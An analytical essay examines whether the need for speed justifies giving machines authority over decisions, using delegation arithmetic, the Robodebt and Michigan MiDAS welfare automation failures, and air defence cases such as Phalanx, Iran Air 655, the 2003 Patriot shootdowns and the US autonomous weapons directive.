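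This mechanism works only if extra capacity attracts extra work and nobody protects the time saved. A hospital that reads scans faster may well receive more scans, but a relay that clears lightning faults faster does not get more faults to clear. An organisation can also decide in advance that reviewers will keep the time the software saves, although it then gives up potential output.

### When a rival shortens the window

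In all of these mechanisms, machine authority spreads to slower decisions or people make themselves busier. In a rivalry, an opponent can reduce the time available for a decision that would otherwise be slow.

In the earlier example, the person decides correctly 98 per cent of the time when they finish, and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time. With a minute to decide, the person succeeds 97 per cent of the time and should keep the decision. Then a rival automates, and the time available shrinks to about 13 seconds on the illustrative curve used earlier, which cuts the person's chance of finishing from 99 to 85 per cent. The person's success rate drops to 0.98 × 0.85, or 83 per cent, so the machine now does better, even though neither side's machine has become more accurate and the person's judgement is as good as it was.

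If both sides go through the same change, the result is also worse than the starting point, because each is now right 90 per cent of the time instead of 97 per cent. Both might prefer to return to the longer window, but a side that slows down alone gains nothing.

Instead of being replaced, the person could try first, with the machine acting only at the deadline. The success rate would then be 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.15, or about 97 per cent, barely worse than the 98 per cent that the same arrangement achieved with a full minute. The shorter window is a reason to add a machine as a backup, but not to remove the person.

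The backup depends on knowing when the deadline is. An aircraft's computer can calculate V1, but a commander cannot calculate when an enemy will fire. A machine that waits for the last moment may wait too long, so there is pressure to let it act early, and each second taken from the person reduces the benefit of having one. With a window of two seconds, the combined arrangement succeeds 92 per cent of the time and the machine alone 90 per cent. A military might easily decide that two percentage points do not justify keeping a person involved.

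Merely expecting an adversary to automate may be enough to start this process. Heins, a US Air Force major, argues that an adversary may automate killing to act faster than the United States can respond, and that the United States would then have no choice but to automate too. An officer on the other side could make the same argument about the United States. Bode and Huelss expect that once one state introduces such weapons, their perceived advantages will put pressure on others to follow.

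This argument holds only if acting first matters a great deal and the rivals cannot make an agreement they trust. A defender can make acting first matter less without a treaty. Sensors placed further forward give more time to decide, and shelters or dispersed forces reduce the harm from a late decision.

When machine authority spreads through rivalry, the window really is short by the time the machine takes over, so the spread is not creep. A rule that sends a weapon back for review when people have more time would never apply. Rivalry over fast decisions also does not necessarily affect slow ones. If a missile arrives in 13 seconds instead of 60, a government still has weeks to decide whether to send a ship within range. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists too little reaction time among the ways in which people can lose control, but adds that losing it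 at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Machine authority would spread upwards only if rivals also competed on the speed of planning.

### A first step taken on purpose

The mechanisms so far could all operate without anyone planning them. Heins, however, proposes that the United States begin with defensive autonomous weapons, because these would be "more politically palatable" and would help it develop the technology for offensive ones if it needed them.

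Heins argues that using defensive weapons in combat would test most of what offensive weapons need, because both have to observe, decide and act. A swarm of drones built to protect an aircraft carrier's flight deck could, with minimal reprogramming, disrupt flights from an enemy's carrier. Experience with defensive systems would also build the trust commanders need before they accept offensive ones. Heins expects the growing reliance on such systems to be "a matter of evolution, not revolution", at least at first.

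This combines all three of Volokh's mechanisms, because the first step is small, makes the second cheaper and changes attitudes to it. Volokh thinks it can be reasonable to judge a modest proposal partly by what else its supporters want. On that reasoning, a person who opposes offensive autonomous weapons has reason to scrutinize a defensive one when Heins advocates it, even if the defensive weapon is a good idea.

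But Heins wrote the paper to meet a course requirement at the US Naval War College, and states in it that the views are personal and not necessarily those of the college or the Navy. The paper is good evidence that by 2018 an officer had thought of using defence as a first step, but not that the Department of Defense adopted the idea.

The paper also changes its reasons, using speed to justify the first machines and a different argument to support wider authority. Existing defensive systems act alone because people respond too slowly. Much of Heins's more general case against constant human supervision rests on the risk that an enemy could jam or hijack the radio link between the weapon and its operator. That risk would be a reason for autonomy even on a mission that lasted for days.

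Heins also recommends that the United States support an international ban on using autonomous weapons offensively. Volokh argues that a firm barrier against a second step can make the first easier to accept, because people who fear the second can then safely support the first. A ban on offensive use might reassure opponents of defensive systems in this way. But Heins would also continue research on technology with both defensive and offensive uses, so that the United States could respond if another country attacked with autonomous weapons. That research would keep offensive use easy to adopt even while the ban forbade it.

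### Would it have happened anyway?

All of these mechanisms are plausible, but they are hard to confirm. Showing that A led to B, rather than merely preceded it, requires knowing what would have happened without A, which nobody can observe directly. Volokh considered including detailed histories in the article but decided against it because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after registration, but even in these cases Volokh says only that registration probably made confiscation easier.

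A shared cause could easily produce the same sequence with machines. Suppose that machines become more accurate over the years and that people follow the delegation rule each time. In the earlier example, a machine takes over the two-second decision once it is right more than 29 per cent of the time, the 20-second decision at about 90 per cent and the one-minute decision at about 97 per cent. Machine authority spreads from fast decisions to slow ones, although no decision has influenced any other.

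Comparing organisations does little to show whether automating fast decisions leads to automating slow ones, unless one accounts for a shared cause such as good software. Suppose half of all organisations have good software, and 80 per cent of them automate their fast decisions and 80 per cent their slow ones. In the other half, both figures are 20 per cent. Within each half, the two choices are independent. Of all the organisations that automated their fast decisions, 68 per cent also automated their slow ones, compared with 32 per cent of those that did not. Automating fast decisions seems to more than double the chance of automating slow ones, but in this example it has no effect. The difference disappears when one compares only organisations with equally good software.

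Better evidence would come from the details, since each mechanism should leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Use sets the standard | Officials cite the supervision of an earlier, faster system as sufficient for a slower one |
| Lower cost | The later system reuses the earlier one's equipment, software or legal approval |
| Changed attitudes | Support for the later system rises after officials approve the earlier one, mostly among people without firm views |
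| Small steps | Many extensions, none large enough to trigger a full review |
| Function creep | An old approval covers a new activity |
| Stretched systems | Workload or pace rises after the first automation, and people then start to miss deadlines |
| Rivalry | The window shortens after a competitor automates, or after people begin to expect it |

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, observe that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require justification, so a slippery slope in those fields is first of all a series of arguments. Written reasons for approving machines are therefore especially useful evidence of whether the speed argument spread. If it did, some of the people who approved machines for slower decisions should have used it. If they wrote about wages or error rates instead, the earlier machines may still have made the later ones cheaper, but the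 speed argument was not the reason for approving them.

Cases in which the second step never came are just as informative, and Volokh recommends studying them, but they are easy to misread. A first step can make the second less likely, for example by failing badly or alerting opponents. And if people stopped at the first step because they feared the second, the warning may have been correct and may have worked. But if someone treats every extension as proof of the slope and every limit that held as proof of vigilance, no evidence could count against their theory. Avoiding this requires asking whether anyone tried to take the second step and what stopped them.

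## The view that cost, staffing and accuracy drive automation, whatever the speed

On this third view, organisations automate decisions that aren't urgent because machines cost less than staff, apply rules more consistently or seem more accurate, and they would have done so even if no fast system had ever existed. For example, a welfare agency that suspects it overpaid someone three years ago can take another month to make sure. If organisations automate such decisions anyway, the spread of machine authority may have little to do with the cases in which people are too slow.

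Cost, staffing and accuracy are ordinary reasons to automate, and often good ones. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the Australian inquiry into Robodebt, a disastrous automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, still accepted that automation can improve the "consistency, accuracy and transparency" of official decisions. Similar reasons might explain why airlines removed the flight engineer, the third crew member in older cockpits, and why grid operators let computers choose the cheapest mix of power stations.

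Decisions without a deadline are therefore a useful comparison group, because a short decision window cannot explain why organisations automate them.

### A rule that leaves out time

When a person has plenty of time, the delegation rule compares only the accuracy of the machine, m, with that of the person, h. An organisation with a budget also compares costs. Let c be what it costs a person to decide a case, d what it costs the machine, and L the harm from a wrong decision. The machine is then the better choice overall when

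c − d > (h − m) × L

Suppose a person costs $400 per case and is right 98 per cent of the time, while a machine costs $10 and is right 90 per cent of the time. The machine saves $390 per case but makes eight more mistakes in every hundred, so it is worth using if a mistake does less than $4,875 of harm. That threshold is the same however much time there is to decide, so a machine that is less accurate than the staff can be worth using even when the decision is not urgent.

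The result depends heavily on whose harm L includes. An agency that counts only its own losses will leave out most of the harm to a person it wrongly accuses, and so will automate too much. The problem can be worse when the agency is deciding whether somebody owes it money, because a false debt that the person pays looks the same in the accounts as a real one.

### How Robodebt raised debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Before it began, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, already compared the earnings people reported with what their employers told the tax office. This produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 highest-risk cases, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). An officer checked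 the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments.

Under Robodebt, the system could record a debt based on the tax office's figure without any of those checks. By law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but the figure was a total for a longer period, often a year. If the person did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy, or simply confirmed that the total was right, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights. Wherever the average was higher than the benefit rules allowed, the system recorded an overpayment.

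In an invented example, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system averages her annual income of $13,000 over 26 fortnights and counts the resulting $500 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to owe $200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,600, although she actually owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to $2,860.

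Many people on benefits had casual or intermittent work, and the Federal Court concluded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials responsible. Glenn noted that averaging could also produce too small a debt, but the department's analysis had found that it increased debts by 13 per cent overall, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

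The person accused acted as the human on the loop, since the debt went ahead unless that person stopped it. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces. Some had moved house since they last claimed. Others had no payslips; the department's website had told people to keep them for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

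The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. An earlier settlement had provided A$112 million on top of refunds.

The 2023 Royal Commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that the scheme failed to deliver the promised savings. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

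Not all of this was due to the computer. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Much of the expected saving came from dropping the inquiries to employers, which required no new software.

### The reasons officials gave

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report includes officials' emails and drafts from 2014 and 2015. In November 2014, an official wrote that the department had received matches for 260,000 people for the latest financial year but had the resources for about 30,000 reviews. In a draft proposal the following month, officials wrote that a digital process would let the department deal with work that "currently exceeds our capacity". In a January 2015 briefing, they described the existing reviews as manual and "staff intensive", and estimated that 866,857 automated reviews would bring in A$1.2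 billion, or roughly A$1,400 each.

At 20,000 reviews a year, the backlog would have taken 43 years to clear, even if no new cases had arrived. But 15 times as many staff could have kept up with the 300,000 discrepancies that appeared each year. More staff would have removed the need for the machine, so by that test the problem was the volume of cases rather than the speed at which people work.

The department did not expect extra staff to pay for themselves, so it did not hire them. Its head, Kathryn Campbell, told senators in 2015 that acting on the discrepancies had at times cost more than it would recover, but that the cost had since fallen, according to iTnews' *DHS discovers $1.7bn in welfare fraud through data matching*. Volume and cost are hard to separate here, because a department that is short of staff has usually decided that more staff are not worth the money.

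These reasons include neither the deadline argument nor rivalry, since nobody was competing with the department to collect the debts. The closest thing to a deadline in the emails is a remark that the reviews would clear the backlog before a new payroll reporting system arrived in 2016. That date may have been convenient, but the new system would not have made any debt impossible to assess.

Until 2016, the Australian government effectively had six years to start proceedings to recover welfare debts. Parliament lengthened this window by removing the limit in the same year that the online system went into full operation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit. The scheme meets two of the three conditions for creep, a longer decision window and growing machine authority, but not the third, because officials justified it on financial grounds rather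 than by its speed.

The Australian Government's *Welfare integrity measures* (2015) said that a new payment system in the 2015 budget could cut the processing of some family benefit claims from weeks to seconds. For the compliance package that included Robodebt, it instead cited better automation, the recovery of old debts and net savings of about A$1.5 billion over four years. Faster processing helps a family waiting for money, but it is a matter of convenience and cost, because a person could still make the decision before it was too late.

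In December 2015 the government added two more years of earnings to the scheme, as part of a package that Information Age reported would save A$2 billion. A year later it added another three years. These extensions were also new decisions with a stated financial reason, so they were not creep.

Some of these official reasons were false. Lawyers and policy staff in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal. But the same two reasons, capacity and savings, appear in both the private emails and the public statements, and the officials had no obvious motive to conceal an argument about urgency,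 because it would have helped their case.

The Robodebt records are public because the scheme failed badly enough to cause two major inquiries. An agency whose automated decisions are cheap, accurate and lawful seldom has to publish its emails, so Robodebt is weak evidence of how often accuracy is the real reason agencies automate.

### Supervision that failed with years to spare

Robodebt's supervisors had years to question its decisions, unlike weapons operators, who may approve a machine's decision because they have only seconds to question it. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to welfare decisions, repeatedly found that averaging income could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual cases but kept using the method. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other people with the same problem had little chance of learning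 about them.

The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information available to the department. That conclusion is no longer accepted, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official in the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the tribunal and the Ombudsman had formal authority to examine the scheme but little real authority over it, because the people who ran it controlled the information and could ignore unwelcome rulings.

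Real supervision requires time to deliberate, but time alone doesn't ensure it. An approval given without real review is weak evidence by itself that machine authority has spread from fast decisions to slower ones, since supervision can fail this way without any time pressure.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to process unemployment insurance. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93 per cent of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

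The system falsely accused at least 20,000 people during almost two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. State records indicated that a fault in importing data often caused the system to accuse people based on incomplete information.

The 93 per cent figure applies only to the cases the state had reviewed, and the remaining cases may have been different. But even if every other accusation was correct, 20,000 false ones out of 53,633 would be an error rate of 37 per cent. The results of appeals suggest a rate closer to 93 per cent. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, although people who appeal are probably more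 likely than others to be innocent.

No deadline required a machine to make these accusations. Shortly before a critical audit, the agency began requiring employees to review fraud findings before issuing them, according to a Boing Boing (2016) post quoting the Guardian. The agency could restore human review because these decisions left time for it, unlike those of a relay.

The people accused did face a deadline. Auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not notified them properly, so they could not appeal in time. Robodebt was similarly unbalanced, because the agency running it could take years to raise a question, and the person then had to answer it or accept the debt.

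With MiDAS, Michigan gave a machine authority over a decision that could wait, but the case is weaker evidence than Robodebt about motives. The system's error rates do not show whether Michigan wanted to save money, catch more fraud or process claims faster, and there is no equivalent here of the Australian emails.

### Reviewers who can only ask the machine again

Some newer Australian programmes restrict human reviewers more directly. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) describes automated assessments of vulnerable people that a human reviewer cannot overrule. A person who disagrees with the result can ask the department or the Administrative Review Tribunal for a review, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, which the system again decides.

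The usual labels do not describe these reviewers' role well. They have enough time to hear a case and send it back, but they are not allowed to decide it. Their formal authority is narrower than that of the tribunal members who rejected Robodebt debts, and the amount of time available does not explain the difference.

A ban on overruling the system would make sense if the aim were to save work or to keep decisions consistent, because two reviewers might treat the same person differently. But a critic's article is poor evidence of what officials intended, so the official justification remains unclear. Consistency would also be a weak defence if the assessments were wrong. Robodebt was consistent, and the Royal Commission criticised it for that, calling it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

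The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, and a body to monitor and audit the decisions. According to an article in The New Daily, nothing has changed more than two years later.

### Is a shortage of staff a shortage of time?

Someone who thinks the speed argument spreads can reply that volume is a form of speed, because calling 20,000 reviews a year too few amounts to saying that people work too slowly. On this reading, Robodebt is an example of the speed argument spreading to decisions that leave time to deliberate, since a machine took over when people could not keep up.

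This is partly right, because volume can create real deadlines when each case has a time limit, as with the reviewer who misses the thirteenth case of the hour. But discrepancies in the Robodebt backlog could stay unreviewed, and most had for years. The government lost some money that way, but it could check the largest discrepancies and leave the rest.

The reply also applies too broadly. Almost every labour-saving machine, including a washing machine, lets fewer people do more work in a day. If that counts as an argument from speed, the argument had spread everywhere long before anyone automated a missile defence, and the claim that it spreads is no longer about short decision windows.

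The other reply is that familiarity with fast automation makes slow automation easier to accept. People who already trust a computer to stop a car may be less troubled by one that assesses a debt. This is plausible, and it is hard to rule out because people don't give such familiarity as a reason in budget proposals.

But the department's own data matching was a more obvious precedent for Robodebt than any fast machine. The department had been matching data since 1991, and had compared earnings with tax records since 2004. For years officers used a match only as a sign of where to look. From 2015 a match could be enough to establish a debt. The department had also stored its matches since 2010–11, which made it much cheaper to go back over old years. This looks a lot like Volokh's account of how a first step lowers the cost of a second, but here the first step was slow and had no deadline.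 A slippery slope can therefore start from a decision that people had time to make.

Cost and staffing are therefore enough to explain at least one large extension of machine authority. This does not show that they explain the extensions in air defence or finance, where there is little time to decide and rivals compete. The three views could each be right about different tasks.

They do make different predictions, which the table sets out.

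| Question | Speed justifies only a limited delegation | Speed opens the way to wider authority | Cost, staffing and accuracy drive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does supervision stay real? | Yes, where people have time; elsewhere they set limits beforehand | No; it becomes a formality for fast decisions and then for slower ones | Only while the organisation is willing to pay for it, however much time there is |
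| Does the argument cross to slower tasks? | No; slower tasks need separate evidence, such as accuracy | Yes; people cite speed, or the earlier approval, where there is time to deliberate | No; machines take over slower tasks for other reasons |
| Are the reasons given at each extension about time? | Yes, and the window really is too short for a person | Yes at first; later reasons mention speed even when the window is long | Mostly no; they are about money, staff or errors, and time appears only as volume |
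| Can a limit survive time pressure? | Yes, if people set it in advance and missing the deadline is tolerable | Rarely; rivals, workload or small revisions wear it down | Yes, if keeping it is cheap or a court or regulator enforces it; budget pressure is the greater threat |

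## Air and missile defence: did human supervision stay real, and did the exception stay narrow?

Air defence has used speed to justify machine authority for longer than almost any other field. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the problem to the years between the world wars, when faster aircraft began to leave gunners too little time to work out where to aim.

### From plotting aircraft to firing at missiles

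At first, machines only helped with the arithmetic. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight, introduced during the Second World War, calculated how far ahead of an aircraft to aim, but a gunner still followed the aircraft and fired. Radar provided information but did not make decisions. In the Battle of Britain, headquarters staff filtered the radar reports, plotted them and passed them to the fighter squadrons.

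SAGE automated much of that plotting in the late 1950s. Its computers combined reports from many radars and calculated courses for interceptors, while operators still gave the orders. The reason for automating was largely the number of aircraft, and only partly speed. A radar line 1,500 kilometres out would give 100 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 900 kilometres per hour. That is long enough for people to deal with one bomber, but following hundreds of aircraft at once by telephone and plotting board is much harder.

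Missiles left defenders less time to react. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles, and navies worried that their own ships could not respond in time. The United States then developed Phalanx, a gun with its own radar that defends a ship at close range. It entered service at the end of the 1970s, and by 2017 more than 850 had been built for over twenty states. Aegis, which connects a warship's radar and computers to its longer-range missiles, dates from the same period. According to a history that Bode and Watts quote, planners thought that reaction time, firepower and availability in all conditions no longer matched the threat. Of these three concerns, only reaction time is about how quickly a ship must respond. The US Army's Patriot, a land-based missile system, was first intended to shoot down aircraft and later took on ballistic missiles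 as well.

For most of this history, machines gained authority as the time available to decide fell. This is the opposite of authority spreading to decisions that leave time to deliberate, and it fits the view that speed justifies limited delegation.

### What a close-in gun does by itself

In automatic mode, a gun such as Phalanx works roughly like this:

1. The crew switches it to automatic. No person has to approve anything after that.
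2. A search radar looks for objects approaching the ship, and a computer calculates their speed and path.
3. The computer compares each object with limits that people set beforehand, to decide whether it counts as a threat.
4. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. Phalanx can reportedly track up to six targets at a time, according to Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry.
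5. The gun turns and fires. Its radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim.
6. When the threat is gone, the gun stops firing and the search resumes.

A crew member can stop the gun at any point, so a human is on the loop. Bode and Watts call this a "time-restricted veto".

The time available to decide depends on the missile. Suppose the gun's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, and the gun must open fire by the time the missile is 2 kilometres away because the bullets need time to reach it. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers the 4 kilometres in between in about 13 seconds. In general, the time available is the detection distance minus the firing distance, divided by the missile's speed. The table applies this formula to other cases. The distances and speeds are round numbers for illustration, not the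 specifications of any weapon.

| Attacker | Detected at 6 km | Detected at 25 km | Detected at 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone, 50 m/s | 80 seconds | 8 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | 13 seconds | 77 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Supersonic missile, 700 m/s | 6 seconds | 33 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Hypersonic missile, 1,700 m/s | 2 seconds | 14 seconds | 58 seconds |

On the illustrative numbers used earlier, a person succeeds 83 per cent of the time with 13 seconds to decide and 63 per cent with 6 seconds, while the machine succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A person would do worse in practice, because the radar and computer use up part of the window before the person has anything to look at. The case for letting the gun fire by itself is strong here.

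The justification from speed is weaker in the top row. Bode and Watts observe that armed groups and states in the Middle East now attack with small drones that often fly slowly. A person has time to deal with one of these drones, even at short range, but may not have time to deal with fifty. If a crew left its gun in automatic mode against single slow drones and still gave speed as the reason, that would be creep as defined earlier. It is hard to tell from public sources whether any crew does this.

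Detecting the missile earlier doesn't necessarily give the gun's operator more time either, because the gun is the last layer of a ship's defence and fires at whatever the longer-range weapons have missed. The crew can really decide only whether to switch the gun to automatic, and they may have hours to do that. They can consider whether an attack is likely and whether friendly aircraft are nearby. This supervision can be real, but it happens before there is a target.

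Crews can choose a mode that is too automatic or one that is not automatic enough. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx on standby.

### Did the operator's role shrink?

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, and studied four cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision. They call the remaining control meaningless in two senses. Operators can't deliberate because the systems they supervise are too fast and complex, and a series of small delegations has reduced what people mean by control without anyone openly deciding that it should.

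Bode and Watts also argue that the difference between being in the loop and on the loop can disappear when a system operates at machine speed, because having a few seconds to approve a target the computer has chosen is much the same as having a few seconds to object to it.

The catalogue is better evidence about the machines than about their operators. Watts explains that it draws on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, reports by non-governmental organisations and news coverage. These sources indicate roughly what a system could do, but usually cannot establish the operator's role in authorising a strike. The evidence about operators comes mainly from the four failures, which Bode and Watts chose because they were failures. Thousands of uneventful watches, in which an operator correctly held fire, produce no inquiry reports. The study therefore shows convincingly that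 supervision can exist in name only, but not how often it does.

In Bode and Watts's own history, each of the small steps followed the arrival of a faster aircraft or missile. They present these steps as an erosion of control, and in one sense they are, but the control a gunner had over the weapon in 1943 would have been little use against a supersonic missile.

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators can abort an attack, understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and scrutinise the machine's decision. Operators can gain the necessary understanding by training and paying attention, but scrutinising a decision in 13 seconds is close to impossible. A strict version of the rule would therefore seem to forbid the automatic mode of guns that many navies already have. Devitt disagrees about when control has to happen, and wants a commander to set the limits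 in advance. Bode and Watts accept that such limits are part of control, but regard what the operator can do at the moment of use as decisive. Devitt's position seems more reasonable for a ship in the open sea with no friendly aircraft around, but less so as the sky gets more crowded, because the people who set the limits can foresee less.

### Iran Air 655: people with minutes to decide

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The shootdown is one of Bode and Watts's four cases. The Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, but Aegis did not make the decision to fire.

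The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. According to the US Navy's investigation, Aegis worked as designed, and its recorded data showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. He authorised the launch of two missiles about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. The investigators concluded that the crew, who were under stress and believed they were being attacked, interpreted the information to fit what they expected.

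In the delegation rule, F(T) was close to 1, because nearly everybody would finish a decision in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. But h, the chance that a person who finishes is right, was much lower than usual. The illustrative value of 98 per cent assumes a calm, well-informed person, but the captain was neither and was also fighting a second battle.

Aegis could not have identified the aircraft from correct altitude data alone, because a climbing aircraft is not necessarily civilian. The case therefore does not show that the computer should have decided. The equipment also contributed to the error, since its displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and operators had to compare successive readings. A better display might have saved the flight without any change in who had authority.

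The attack on the Stark the year before helps to explain the captain's haste. Officers in the Gulf knew that the Stark's crew had waited too long. A person who has recently seen the consequences of acting too late may treat a decision as more urgent than it is.

The downing of Iran Air 655 therefore suggests that a human in the loop can exercise very little judgement even with several minutes to think, especially when all the information comes through colleagues and screens. It is poor evidence that automation took the decision away from people.

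### Patriot in 2003: trained to trust the system

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a radar lock. The pilot fired at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

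In the Tornado case, the computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider air defence network. The crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms.

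The crew was in the loop and had a minute to think, which is longer than a Phalanx operator gets, but the machine was their only source of information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the crew had formal authority and the classification software had real authority.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the procedures were designed for. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

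A calculation shows why that ratio matters. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With 40 friendly flights per missile, there are 0.004 false alarms for each real one, so an operator who fires at every alarm is wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time. With 4,000 flights per missile, there are 0.4 false alarms for each real one, and the operator is wrong 29 per cent of the time. The operator needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real, and that depends on the number of friendly flights per missile even when the software stays the same.

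This is perhaps the closest thing to creep in the history of air defence. The Army justified near-automatic firing by a particular threat, then kept the procedures in a war where that threat was rare and the conditions that had made the delegation sensible no longer held. The case does not quite meet the definition of creep, because a missile that did arrive would have left as little time as ever. To catch such a case, a reviewer would need to check how common the targets are as well as how much time there is to decide.

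John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, studied the shootdowns and described a culture in which crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. He argued that automation had turned operators into monitors, a job people do badly. It is hard for anyone to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens and then make a life-or-death decision in a minute. He also argued that Army training drilled crews in routines when they needed practice at judging unusual cases.

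This suggests that supervision failed partly for reasons that money and training could fix. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that experts' concerns led to some changes in practice. They object that nobody used the failures to reconsider whether further automation was desirable. That is a fair complaint about the politics. The sensible engineering response is more human control over anything that could be an aircraft, and not much over a ballistic missile that will land in a minute or two.

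### The exception in writing

The US directive on autonomous weapons treats the need for speed as grounds for exempting some weapons from senior review. Ordinarily, two under secretaries of defense and one of the country's top two military officers must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend against time-critical or saturation attacks from both approvals. These weapons must still pass the usual tests and legal checks, and must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

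The Department of Defense wrote the exemption narrowly in 2012. Its 2023 text widened the exemption with a new clause on uncrewed vehicles and with other changes.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Static defence of manned installations | Installations with personnel, including defence by networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Crewed ships and vehicles | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or elsewhere on a network |
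| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if an operator supervises |
| Must the attack be time-critical or saturating? | Yes | Yes for bases and crewed platforms; no such condition for uncrewed ones |

Networked defence slightly weakens the link between the exemption and short decision times. A distant sensor that detects a missile at 100 kilometres gives people minutes to decide, instead of the seconds a ship's gun would allow. But the exemption still requires an urgent or overwhelming attack.

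The clause on uncrewed vehicles is a bigger change. The window may well be short in practice, since a missile flies just as fast at a robot boat as at a destroyer, but the text no longer requires it to be. The argument for letting the machine decide is also weaker because a missed deadline does less harm. On the earlier numbers for a two-second decision, the machine should decide only if a wrong shot is less than about 7.4 times as bad as a missed deadline. That condition is easily met when missing the deadline means the death of a ship's crew. But mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft is far worse than losing an empty boat, so a person should keep the decision when only empty boats are at risk, even if some are lost as a result.

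The restriction to "materiel" targets offers less protection than it may seem to. The Tornado was materiel, and so was the Airbus.

The department may have added the clause for other reasons, since nobody is on board to supervise the weapon and an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator. But it gave no specific reason in its announcements. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reproduces the official explanation for the update, which cites advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and states that the core of the directive is unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon described the update as "not a major policy change". The exemption did grow, but there is no good evidence that speed was the reason.

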